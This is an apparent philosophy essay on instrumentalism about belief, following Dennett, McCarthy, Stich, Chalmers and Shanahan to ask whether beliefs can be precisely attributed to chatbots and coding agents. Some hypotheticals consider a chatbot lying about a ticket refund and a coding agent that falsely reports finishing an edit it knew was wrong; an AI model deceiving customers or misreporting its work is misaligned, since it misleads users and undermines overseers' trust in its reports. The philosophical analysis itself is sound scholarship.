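# Instrumentalism about belief and the lack of exact criteria for attributing beliefs to AI systems

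## What a belief is, and what instrumentalism says about it

Instrumentalism about belief is a family of views in the philosophy of mind on which a person, an animal or a machine believes something if treating it as a believer helps others to predict and explain what it does. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) worked out the best-known version, beginning in 1971. According to the survey *Instrumentalism*, John Dewey coined the name for a broad pragmatist attitude towards ideas, and in the philosophy of science it came to mean the position that theories are tools for making predictions rather than literal descriptions of nature. Instrumentalism about belief seems to suit AI systems because it sets no conditions on what a believer consists of, but it is much less clear whether it can settle when an AI system has a particular belief.

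Philosophers use the word "belief" more widely than most people do. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define it as the attitude of regarding something as true, and their examples include the beliefs that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. Belief in this sense does not require reflection or doubt, and at any moment a person is thinking about almost none of their beliefs.

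Suppose Ines wheels her bin to the kerb on Thursday night because she believes the refuse lorry comes on Friday morning. The content of her belief is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses and what sentences in different languages can share. Her neighbour may doubt the same proposition, or hope it is true. Ines also wants an empty bin, and without that desire she would not act on her belief by taking the bin out. She is not certain about the lorry, because Monday was a public holiday and the council sometimes shifts its rounds. If she gives the proposition a probability of 0.7, that number is her credence, her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. With a credence of 0.3 she might well do the same, since wheeling out a bin takes little effort and missing a collection means a fortnight of full bags.

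### The main accounts of belief

To say that Ines has this belief is to make an attribution. Philosophers disagree about what makes an attribution true, if anything does.

According to representationalism, a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. On this view, Ines has a stored representation with the content that the lorry comes on Friday, and it is ready for use when she plans her evening. Jerry Fodor took such representations to be sentences in an innate "language of thought", while Fred Dretske took them to be states whose function is to track conditions in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, last revised in 2023) says that most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept the bulk of this picture.

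Dispositionalists hold instead that to believe a proposition is to be disposed to act and react as though it were true. Ines would agree if someone said that the lorry comes on Friday, and she would be surprised to find a full bin on Friday night. What goes on inside her matters only so far as it supports these dispositions. Critics have objected, at least since Roderick Chisholm in 1957, that a belief alone doesn't determine behaviour. Someone who shares Ines's belief but wants to annoy the landlord leaves the bin indoors. A dispositionalist can add the missing desire to the definition, but the definition then relies on mental states of the kind it is meant to analyse. More recent dispositionalists, including Eric Schwitzgebel, accept this. They no longer try to reduce belief to outward behaviour, and they count private reactions, such as silent surprise, among the dispositions.

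Functionalists identify a belief by its typical causes and effects, much as one identifies a hard drive by what it does in a computer, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the causal links they cite most often. Looking at something in good conditions typically causes the belief that it is as it looks. Reflecting on premises one accepts typically causes belief in what plainly follows from them. Believing that an action will bring about an outcome, and desiring that outcome, typically causes an intention to act. A belief also typically leads to an assertion when conditions favour sincerity. Functionalism combines easily with other accounts of belief. Fodor was both a functionalist and a representationalist, and Dennett's view has a functionalist form too.

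Instrumentalists start from the practice of attributing beliefs. A neighbour who can never remember the bin collection day assumes that Ines knows it, so watches for her bin and is seldom wrong. Instrumentalism has two importantly different versions. Ines's having the belief consists either in nothing more than the usefulness of attributing it to her, or in the pattern in her behaviour that makes the attribution useful.

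### Three stances towards a chess computer

Dennett's usual example was a chess-playing computer. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), a critical paper first published in 1981, quotes Dennett's account of three ways to predict what such a machine will do. For example, a human player who has just attacked the machine's queen with a knight might want to predict its reply.

She could take the physical stance, which means working out the machine's physical state and using the laws of nature to trace the effects of her move through the circuits to the machine's response. Dennett thought this would work in principle, but that nobody would attempt it because there are far too many variables.

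From the design stance, she ignores the circuits and reads the program. If the program searches four moves ahead and scores each position by counting pieces, she can work through the same steps on paper and reach the same reply, even if it is a blunder whose consequences appear only on the fifth move. She assumes only that the machine works as its designers intended.

Someone predicting the machine's moves from the intentional stance doesn't need to know its circuits or its program. She treats it as a rational agent that wants to win and believes the knight threatens its queen, so she predicts that it will move the queen or find a better move. She assumes that the machine is well designed as well as free of malfunction. The prediction takes little calculation but is rather imprecise. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance in chess can usually rule out only ninety percent of the legal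 moves, which leaves three in a position with thirty. When the stances conflict, a physical-stance prediction takes precedence over a design-stance one, and a design-stance prediction over an intentional one, but each gain in reliability requires more calculation.

Dennett used the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour one can successfully predict in this last way. He wrote that success is a practical matter, and that one can settle it without asking whether the object *really* has beliefs. The interpreter attributes the beliefs the system ought to have, given what it can perceive, what it needs to know and what has happened to it. The interpreter attributes desires in a similar way, based on the system's needs and the available means of meeting them, and then expects the system to do whatever would be rational for an agent with those beliefs and desires.

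This procedure does not consider the inside of the system. Dennett illustrated this with a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth runs a program that models Mary's mental processes as closely as one likes. Sally runs a different program that produces the same actions from the same inputs, though her delays and errors may not match Mary's. Attributing Mary's beliefs to all three works equally well for predicting what each will do, so from the intentional stance they believe the same things. Stich explains why Dennett wanted this result. If a belief had to be a particular type of brain state, or a state of a particular program, science might one day find that people who supposedly share a belief have no such state in common. It would follow that they do not share the belief, or have no beliefs at all. Dennett thought that nobody could be a responsible agent without beliefs and desires,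 so he wanted an account that such discoveries could not overturn.

### Strict instrumentalism and interpretationism

Writers often conflate several positions under the name "instrumentalism". These positions differ on what the sentence "Ines believes that the lorry comes on Friday" states.

For a strict instrumentalist, the sentence about Ines states no further fact about her. It is a good device for getting predictions. Some of Dennett's early phrases fit this position exactly. He was willing to treat beliefs as "idealized fictions in an action-predicting, action-explaining calculus", and he borrowed Hans Reichenbach's distinction between *illata*, things a theory posits as real, and *abstracta*, constructs used for calculation. Beliefs, he wrote, were abstracta. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "hard instrumentalism" for an uncompromising form of the position, on which beliefs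 do not exist in any sense but talk of them is still useful. It cites W. V. O. Quine as an example, with a caveat.

An interpretationist can say that the sentence is true. On this view, to have a belief is to be interpretable, on the evidence of behaviour, as having it. Donald Davidson, who along with Dennett is one of the two leading interpretationists, imagined trying to understand a being whose language is wholly unfamiliar by watching what it does and says in its surroundings. The interpreter can succeed only by attributing beliefs and desires that make sense of the being's utterances. A believer is a being that could, in principle, be understood in this way. So the interpretationist, unlike the strict instrumentalist, can say what makes an attribution true, and unlike Fodor, can do so without appealing to stored sentences.

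### Real patterns

Dennett later moved a step further towards realism. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) called this position mild realism and began with a printing exercise. A program prints a frame of ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, to make five black bars. It prints the frame six times with different amounts of random noise, and in the noisiest one nobody can see the bars.

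Transmitting a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. A frame with some order can be sent in a shorter message, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, with the following exceptions". Dennett adopted the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, by which a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. He concluded that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can come up with it.

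The number of bits a pattern saves depends on the noise and can be calculated with standard information theory. If noise flips each dot independently with probability *p*, the best code for the exceptions needs on average about 900 × H(*p*) bits, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), and the rule for the bars takes a few more bits. The exceptions take about 73 bits when *p* is 0.01 and about 730 when *p* is 0.25. At 0.45 they take roughly 894, so the bars save about six bits, which is probably fewer than the rule itself takes. At 0.5 the bars save nothing. A pattern can therefore be real by this definition and still save very few bits.

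In practice people rarely want a perfect copy. Dennett imagined two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones bets on the plain bars and accepts a high error rate. Brown finds further order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated rule and errs perhaps 5 percent of the time. Brown may claim that his pattern is more real, but Jones can reply that he calculates less, places more bets and gets just as rich. Dennett agreed with Jones at least that how much error to accept in exchange for simplicity depends on how serious the errors are and how fast one has to decide. Everyday talk of belief, he thought, makes a similar trade-off, which evolution and culture settled long before anyone reflected on it.

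To extend the argument from patterns of dots to believers, he used the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that turn on or off at each tick according to a single rule. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next tick, and any other cell is off. In principle, one can build a general-purpose computer out of such cells and have it play chess against itself. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need around 10¹³ cells. An observer who knows the rule could work out every later state of the grid exactly, since nothing is hidden or left to chance. But an observer who realises that the computer is playing chess need only work out White's best move, instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations. This seems to me the most persuasive part of the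 paper.

It shows that the pattern is there even for someone who fully understands the mechanism, so attributing beliefs need not reflect ignorance of how the system works.

Fodor would count the order in a person's behaviour as real only if a matching order also exists in the brain, with noise on top, as the bars exist in the program that printed them. Dennett replied that many small processes can together produce an order that none of them contains. He illustrated this with a second set of frames, made from blurred clusters of dots. Small groups of neighbouring dots repeatedly "voted" on their colour, and fairly sharp bars emerged without any instruction to print bars.

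Dennett also considered himself slightly less of a realist about belief than Davidson. Davidson compared two equally good interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thought two such interpretations could differ in substance, even about what the person will do next, with no deeper fact to make one of them correct.

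Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, finds Dennett's notion of a pattern too weak and indeterminate to account for realist intuitions about the mind, and complains that Dennett avoids discussing how the intentional level relates to the physical ones. Millhouse (2021) is more sympathetic, but he too thinks it is unclear how far the account commits anyone to realism.

Dennett's own statements do not settle whether he is an instrumentalist about belief. In "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology" (1981) he wrote that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, is instrumentalistic, but a few pages later he placed the ordinary notion of belief midway between illata and abstracta. Ten years later, at the end of "Real Patterns", he asked whether his view was a sort of instrumentalism or a sort of realism. He answered that the view was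 clearer than either label, and left the question to anyone who still found the labels helpful. Stich noticed a more telling hesitation in Dennett's concession that we would revise our opinion of certain "people" if they turned out to be organic puppets under remote control by Martians. The puppets would be exactly as predictable from the intentional stance as before, so if the discovery matters, there must be more to belief than usefulness in prediction.

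### People who reason badly

The intentional stance assumes that a system is rational, and Stich's main objection is to this assumption. An ideally rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself, but no person meets that standard. Stich describes an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. We might explain the error by saying that he made a mistake in a hand calculation, or that he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. These are ordinary explanations, but they attribute to him a set of beliefs that no ideally rational system could have, so they make no sense if "belief" means what an ideally rational system has.

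Dennett suggested that when a prediction fails, we look first for missing information or unusual goals, and doubt the person's rationality last. Stich's counterexample is a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little in change. The customer concludes that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat.

Stich found two lines of defence in Dennett's writings. The hard line keeps the ideal and plays down departures from it. On this view, when someone's beliefs conflict, no coherent intentional description exists, and the interpreter has to use the design stance instead. Dennett sometimes supported this by suggesting that natural selection favours creatures whose beliefs are mostly true. Stich answers that selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill once and then treats every similar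 food as poisonous has many false beliefs but still has a good chance of surviving.

The soft line allows for imperfect believers, with specified limits on memory and reasoning, and observation determines which limits fit a given person. Stich preferred this line, but Dennett had already expressed a doubt about it, writing that fixing a permissible level of error in a theory of belief would be like adding a rule to chess that a game with no more than *k* illegal moves still counts as legal. Stich's own proposal drops the ideal. He argues that we measure other people against ourselves and attribute to them states similar to the ones that would lead us to say the same sentence. That would explain why we can easily attribute beliefs to people who make familiar mistakes, but no longer know what to attribute when their reasoning is really bizarre.

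Dennett replied in "Making Sense of Ourselves" (1981) that rationality, as he meant it, does not require believing all the consequences of one's beliefs, or even perfect consistency. He used "rational" as a general term of approval for ways of thinking, not tied to any particular system of logic. He also argued that the everyday description of the lemonade seller is less definite than it looks. We expect the boy to be surprised when we point out the mistake, because we take him to believe that he gave the right change. But no set of beliefs about the coins and the subtraction fits well as an exact account of what he believed when he went wrong. Dennett also doubted that measuring others against ourselves could replace a theory. Someone who imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind can predict its movements only as well as their knowledge of engineering allows, and imagining another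 person's beliefs likewise requires knowledge.

On this reply, the astronaut no longer has to be a perfect logician to have beliefs, but the standard becomes less precise. Ideal logic was the wrong standard for people, but it was fixed. A general term of approval leaves the interpreter to judge which errors a believer may make and which show that the attribution was mistaken. Dennett had already ruled out a number *k* that would decide this.

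### Why AI systems raise the question

This looseness rarely does harm between people, but it matters in practice with AI systems, most plainly when the question is whether one has lied. Lying is usually defined as saying something one believes to be false, and most versions of the definition add an intention to deceive. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer that her ticket is refundable when it is not. If the chatbot believed the ticket was refundable, it made an honest mistake. If it believed the ticket was not refundable, it may have lied. If it has no beliefs about tickets, it did neither, and the false sentence is more like a misprint.

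The words on the screen are the same in every case, so we can't test whether the chatbot is lying without testing what it believes. Asking the chatbot what it believes isn't enough. As functionalists say, belief leads to assertion in conditions that favour sincerity, and the tester doesn't yet know whether the chatbot is sincere. An instrumentalist would look at the rest of its behaviour, such as whether it goes on to process the refund.

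## How an instrumentalist decides whether an AI system has a belief

Whether the airline's chatbot goes on to process the refund shows what it believes only if we also have some idea of what it wants. A chatbot that wanted to cost the airline money might process refunds it believed to be invalid. An instrumentalist therefore has to settle beliefs and desires together, as one does from the intentional stance. With a choice of system at the start and a check at the end, the stance becomes a procedure for deciding whether an AI system has a given belief:

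1. Choose the system whose behaviour is in question.
2. Assume that it is rational, in the sense that it does what would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true.
3. Assign to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have.
4. Predict what an agent with those beliefs and desires would do.
5. Compare the prediction with what the system does, and revise the beliefs and desires if the two differ.
6. Keep the attribution if it earns its place, which means that it tells the interpreter something she would otherwise have missed or would have needed far more work to find.

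If the airline has given its chatbot the current fare rules, the chatbot ought to believe what those rules say about the customer's ticket. If the airline loaded last year's rules by mistake, the chatbot ought to believe those instead, and the interpreter should expect it to give consistently wrong answers.

The procedure would predict nothing if it did not assume rationality, because an agent that acts at random could do anything, whatever it believed. But rationality may not be a single standard. Interpretationists have traditionally held that the norms of interpretation fix what a believer believes. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, points to research suggesting that people follow a variety of norms when they attribute beliefs to each other. He thinks interpretationists must therefore either give up the idea that norms are part of what belief is, or accept a list of alternative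 norms and let the context decide which applies. On the second option, an engineer repairing the chatbot and a customer deciding whether to trust it might both interpret it correctly but attribute different beliefs to it.

### A thermostat, a robot vacuum and a coding agent

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) applied the procedure to about the simplest machine it could fit, a thermostat. It turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. When the thermostat believes that the room is too cold, it sends a message to the furnace. He ascribed to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle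 of Waterloo, or what it believes. He also saw no need to say that it understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of that phrase is part of our language, not the thermostat's.

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. In his terms, ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is therefore legitimate but of little use until something breaks. When his own house became too hot upstairs, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed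 that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a stuck valve had prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water.

The philosopher John Searle thought it absurd to say that a thermostat has beliefs. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls this his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of the computer and recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed. McCarthy listed three beliefs. The story is funny, but it includes no example of a wrong prediction that comes from attributing those beliefs to the thermostat.

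An interpreter has more grounds for attributing beliefs to a robot vacuum with a map than to a thermostat. Suppose the vacuum has mapped a flat, and the owner leaves a large box in the hallway while it is charging. It ought still to believe that the hallway is clear, given what its sensors have picked up, and to want to cover the floor, given its purpose. The owner can therefore predict that it will set off down the hallway, meet the box, go round it, and perhaps take another route next time. The thermostat's beliefs concern only the current temperature at its sensor, whereas the vacuum's behaviour depends on a record of rooms it is not in, so it can be wrong about them for hours. The belief that the hallway is clear also helps to predict several different journeys, such as from the kitchen to the bedroom or back to the charger.

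A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run programs. Suppose a developer asks one to raise the number of times a payment service retries a failed charge from three to five. The agent opens a settings file and changes the number. But a colleague had moved the service's settings to a new file that morning and left the old one in place, and the agent edited the old one.

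The interpreter attributes to the agent a desire to set the limit to five and a false belief that the file is current. She can then predict that the agent will report that it has made the change. If a test still counts only three attempts, the agent will probably look for a mistake in its edit, or restart the service, before it looks for another file. If she mentions the new file, it will repeat the edit there. If the agent instead believed the file was out of date and only wanted to look as though it had finished, it would have little reason to run the test. The edit and the report fit an honest mistake and a deception equally well, so she needs to see what the agent does afterwards.

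McCarthy wrote that a person can often correct a fault in a program by diagnosing it as a false belief, then examining the details only closely enough to find how the program represents the belief and what caused it. He thought there were reasons to ascribe beliefs to a program even when we have its full code. The program's state at a given moment usually cannot be observed directly, and a simulation of the program and its surroundings may run a billion times too slowly. Ascribing beliefs can also support general statements about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations would establish. He also expected the beliefs to be close to the structure the designer had in mind. That is plausible for a program written by hand, but much less so for a language model, because its engineers train it on text rather than writing the rules it follows.

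### Why a lectern has no beliefs

As described so far, the procedure also works on furniture. Dennett raised this problem in "True Believers" (1981), using the lectern in the hall where he was lecturing. If the lectern were a rational agent that believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, we would predict that it would not move, and it never does. If correct prediction were enough for belief, the lectern and everything else would have beliefs.

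Dennett replied that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern gives us no predictive power we did not already have. Everybody knew the lectern would do nothing, and he had picked its beliefs and desires to fit. We can make the same prediction more easily from its weight and the floor beneath it alone. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) state the general requirement that attributing beliefs and desires to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical system or as an artifact.

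McCarthy used a different rule to deny beliefs to stones. He wrote B(*s*, *p*) for the statement that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*, so each candidate for B is a complete scheme for assigning beliefs to the machine. By his criteria, the beliefs a scheme assigns should include enough of their own obvious consequences, be as consistent as possible, and change reasonably as observations and messages arrive. The machine should tend to do what it believes will achieve its goals, and it should believe what it asserts unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. McCarthy also preferred economical schemes. If B₁ assigns only some of the beliefs that B₂ assigns, but accounts for every change of state and every output that B₂ accounts for, then B₁ is better. A stone does nothing, so a scheme that assigns it no beliefs accounts for its behaviour as well as any other and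 is better because it is more economical.

The lectern fails both McCarthy's test and Dennett's, but the thermostat may pass McCarthy's and fail Dennett's. McCarthy's test compares one assignment of beliefs with another, and assigning the thermostat no beliefs leaves its switching unexplained. Dennett's test compares explanations that use beliefs with those that don't, and anyone who knows how the sensor works the switch can predict the thermostat well without attributing beliefs to it.

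McCarthy knew that his criteria were vague. He expected further thought to make them somewhat more precise, but he wanted them to stay rather vague because we wish to ascribe belief in a whole family of cases. Since different schemes for ascribing beliefs can disagree, he proposed that a machine believes *p* only if every reasonably good scheme assigns it that belief. He doubted that radically different schemes would often turn out equally good for any system of practical interest. If they did, he argued, we would already have noticed ambiguities in our acquaintances' beliefs that we could not resolve. This is fair evidence about people, but a coding agent may differ from people in the very respects that make people easy to interpret.

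### How useful the attribution has to be

Writers who accept this procedure differ on what justifies an attribution. The least demanding condition is convenience. Dennett wrote in 2009 that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system (quoted in List 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*). "Voluminously" presumably excludes the lectern, which yields the same prediction every time. List thinks many people will still object that this definition seems to make agency depend too much on the interpreter. He asks instead whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. He points out that the human sciences already view people this way, and that to stop, they would have to replace every reference to choice with a reference to an impersonal causal process.

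Dennett's reply about the lectern sets a higher standard, because the attribution is judged against other explanations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a planning program, can meet this standard. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town inhabited by language agents. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident it met, asked them what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that without the goal, little unifies these many conversations or explains why the party gradually took shape.

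The example shows well how much a single desire can explain, but the contrast between that explanation and one based on the program is less clear than it looks. The agent's initial description stated its goal in a sentence of plain English, and its program passed that sentence to the language model when it was time to make a plan. Someone who explains the party by describing how the program works will therefore mention the same goal. It is hard to say whether this is a rival explanation that works about as well or the same explanation with more detail.

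The most demanding condition is that the attribution be indispensable. In its strict form, nobody could meet it. McCarthy remarked that ascribing mental qualities is perhaps never logically required, even for humans, since one can in principle trace the physical causes instead. But he thought we may need to ascribe them to express reasonably briefly what we know about a machine's state. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, use a practical version of the condition, which requires that attributing mental states be essential for predicting something efficiently and accurately. Including efficiency makes the condition possible to meet, but whether a system meets it then depends on how much time and computing power the predictor has.

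Here is how the conditions apply to the four examples, if the predictor is an ordinary person with no special equipment.

| System | Is the attribution convenient? | Does it improve on simpler explanations? | Is it indispensable in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lectern | No, since everyone already knows that it will stay put | No | No |
| Thermostat | Slightly, mainly when there is a fault | Rarely, because the mechanism is simple | No |
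| Robot vacuum with a map | Yes | For its owner, often; for its engineers, less often | Probably not |
| Coding agent | Yes | Usually | Plausibly |

The coding agent does well under every condition, partly because the alternatives to ascribing beliefs to it are poor. Nobody can work out its next edit by hand from the billions of numbers in its language model. McCarthy thought that ascribing mental qualities is most useful for entities whose structure we know very incompletely. If engineers could one day read a language model as easily as they read the wiring of a thermostat, the agent might lose some of its advantage in the table even if its behavior stayed the same.

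Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini borrow the philosopher William Child's distinction between pure and supplemented interpretationism. According to pure interpretationism, being interpretable as having a belief is sufficient for having it. Supplemented interpretationism adds that certain background conditions must also hold. Some pure versions might imply that thermometers have beliefs, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat Dennett's comparison with simpler explanations as a supplement that avoids this.

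Other supplements would change the view more. For example, excluding Dennett's Martian-controlled puppets requires a condition about where the control comes from. An interpretationist who adds this condition must find out how an AI system produces its behaviour before deciding whether it has beliefs. Dennett's comparison with simpler explanations does not officially require this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable form of interpretationism predicts that language agents have beliefs and desires, and that many forms predict the same of simpler systems.

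### Quasi-belief

Most philosophers do not accept that behaviour of the right sort is sufficient for belief. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, therefore describes the systems we interact with as quasi-agents that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. According to his definition, quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour is interpretable as believing that *p*, "according to an appropriate interpretation scheme". Interpretationists offer the same condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new word, so that people can discuss what a language model quasi-believes while they continue to disagree about whether it believes anything.

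Chalmers warns that a system can easily have quasi-beliefs, even without any mental states. His example is a Roomba with a map, whose behaviour can be interpreted as believing that the apartment occupies a certain space and desiring to traverse it. For Chalmers, the Roomba clearly has quasi-beliefs, but this is no evidence either way about whether it has a mind.

Congdon thinks the concept of quasi-belief applies too easily to tell us much about language models. ELIZA, a basic chatbot from the 1960s, arguably had a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet a conversation with a modern chatbot seems to him different in kind. He argues that philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a language model has a quasi-belief or an actual one. Whether he is right depends on why one is asking. A developer whose agent edited the wrong file can correct the agent once she knows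 what it quasi-believes, whether or not it has actual beliefs. Someone who wants to know whether an airline's chatbot deserves blame for lying might reasonably want to know whether it has actual beliefs too.

Attributing quasi-beliefs rather than beliefs still requires deciding which interpretation scheme is appropriate and how well the behaviour has to fit it, and people may decide differently, just as they do for belief. Chalmers's definition of quasi-belief removes the dispute about whether interpretable behaviour is enough for belief, but people who accept the definition can still disagree about whether a thermostat's behaviour is interpretable in the required way.

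### Which entity in a chat is the believer?

The first step of the procedure, choosing a system, is trivial for a thermostat but not for a chatbot. Suppose the airline's chatbot tells one customer that her ticket is refundable and, at the same moment, tells another customer with the same kind of ticket that his is not. Some system has apparently expressed a false belief or lied, and Chalmers considers four things that system might be.

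The model is the set of numerical weights that training produces. If the model is the believer, it seems to have contradictory beliefs about the same fare. Chalmers rejects the model as the believer on the more basic ground that weights do nothing until hardware uses them to compute a reply.

A hardware instance is a particular set of chips that runs the model. The chips usually process many people's conversations at once, and the operator can move a conversation to other chips without the customer noticing. An interpreter who followed a single set of chips would see fragments of conversations about refunds, recipes and homework, and could hardly explain them by one set of beliefs and desires.

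A virtual instance is a running copy of the model that different hardware may implement at different times. According to *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, Chalmers compares it to an Amazon shopping cart. Machines around the world implement the cart, but it is still a real object that a shopper can fill and return to. He looks for something else to identify as the interlocutor, because the operator can switch models halfway through a conversation and the user still seems to be talking to the same interlocutor.

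Chalmers settles on the thread, a series of model instances connected by one conversation. When the customer sends a message, an instance receives the conversation so far and produces the next reply. The instance that handles her next message receives the same history plus that reply, which makes it the successor of the earlier one. The history serves as the thread's memory. In the abstract of his talk on the paper, Chalmers describes the quasi-agents we interact with as "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". On this account, the airline's two customers are talking to different quasi-agents, and neither contradicts itself.

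Congdon broadly agrees but doubts that threads hold together as well as Chalmers needs them to. In some language models, different parts of the network handle different tokens, the short pieces of text that make up a reply. He suspects that one could alternate between two companies' models from one token to the next and still get a coherent reply. He concludes that threads, if they exist, exist at the level of the single token. This is less damaging to Chalmers's view than it sounds, because in the definition Congdon quotes, an instance succeeds another by receiving its conversational history, and the two don't have to run the same model. Alternating models would divide the thread into more and shorter segments. It would be more of a problem if the conversation could no longer be interpreted as coming from one agent, but Congdon expects the reply to stay coherent.

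Another candidate is the character, the person-like thing that a language model simulates in a conversation. Jonathan Birch has argued that characters are only projections in the user's mind. Since several models may take part in simulating one character, he thinks there is no single entity with a mind that the character could be. Keeling and Street oppose this view, which they call illusionism. A character and a thread can have different beliefs. Suppose a trainer at the airline asks the chatbot to play an angry customer who is certain that her ticket is refundable, so that new staff can practise refusing her. The character believes that the ticket is refundable, but if the trainer stops the exercise and asks about the fare, the chatbot may correctly answer that it is not. An interpreter who treated the whole thread as the speaker would have to attribute contradictory beliefs to it or treat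 the earlier statements as acting.

*The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the instance, the model or the persona. This is not necessarily a problem for an instrumentalist. If the airline is considering withdrawing its chatbot, it needs to predict what the model will do across thousands of conversations, while a customer needs to predict only her own. But "the chatbot believes the ticket is refundable" has no definite truth value until someone specifies which of these things "the chatbot" refers to. Calling the belief a quasi-belief does not help, because a quasi-belief also has to belong to something.

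### Shanahan's case for caution

Someone could accept this whole procedure and still think it unwise to use the word "belief" for language models. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argued that the better these systems become at mimicking human language, the more likely we are to see them as more human than they are. Words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make this worse because they carry philosophical assumptions. He recommended that we keep reminding ourselves how the systems work. This advice about language conflicts with the intentional stance only in emphasis. The stance lets an interpreter ignore the mechanism as long as her predictions succeed, and Shanahan worries about what else she will assume while ignoring it. For example, a developer who says that her agent believes a file is current may also expect it to remember her correction next week, as a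 colleague would, even though it may have no record of the conversation.

Some readers thought Shanahan was denying that language models could have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he replied that he had meant to urge caution about anthropomorphic language, not to take a metaphysical position on belief or support deflationary views of what the models can do. He wrote that the word "belief" is most naturally used to make sense of embodied creatures like ourselves, whose behaviour changes in response to what they find out by interacting with the world. A simple chatbot cannot find out whether a pot is full of water. The need for caution gradually lessens as engineers add capabilities, starting with the ability to take in images as well as text.

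*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is more permissive. It defends the everyday practice of attributing mental states to language models as a reasonable starting point, open to correction by later evidence, provided that the states are metaphysically undemanding, such as knowledge, belief and desire. It recommends greater caution about consciousness. This division suits instrumentalists, for whom belief makes about as few metaphysical demands as a mental state can. But Shanahan's practical concern applies even to undemanding states, because someone can attribute a belief in the thinnest possible sense and still be misled by the word's associations.

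By Shanahan's standard, the coding agent is a better candidate for belief than a chatbot that only answers questions. Neither can look into a pot, but the agent can open a file, run a test, and change what it does when the test fails.

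## The argument that the criteria are not exact enough

A developer may be satisfied that her coding agent has beliefs and still not know whether it believed it had edited the right file when it reported its change. Usually she doesn't need to know, because she can just correct the file. But suppose an airline's contract with its software supplier forbids the chatbot from telling customers anything it believes to be false. The two companies then need a specification of belief precise enough that competent testers working separately would reach the same verdict about the same reply.

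The case against using instrumentalism for this has four premises:

1. A specification of AI belief must settle, in the cases on which decisions depend, whether this system believes this proposition on this occasion.
2. According to instrumentalism, a system holds a belief when attributing it is useful enough.
3. "Useful enough" has open parameters, and reasonable settings of them give different verdicts in those cases.
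4. Instrumentalism does not choose the setting.

It follows that instrumentalism is unsuitable as a specification as it stands.

Premise 2 fairly summarises what instrumentalists have written. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defined a believer as a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, quotes Chalmers's definition of interpretationism, under which a system has a belief "roughly" if attributing it makes sense of the system's behaviour and helps to predict more of it "in a wide range of cases". Neither definition specifies how reliable the predictions must be or how wide the range. A strict instrumentalist would ask when the attribution is acceptable, not when the belief exists, but would need the same details.

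### Five open parameters

An open parameter is a choice that must be made before an account can give a verdict, but that the account leaves open. The most obvious one here is the threshold for how well the attribution has to predict. Dennett says the intentional strategy works on clams, on apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even on lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, and used this idea to work out how to protect Dennett's water pump. Lightning presumably isn't predictable "voluminously" enough to be a believer, but Dennett gives no figure.

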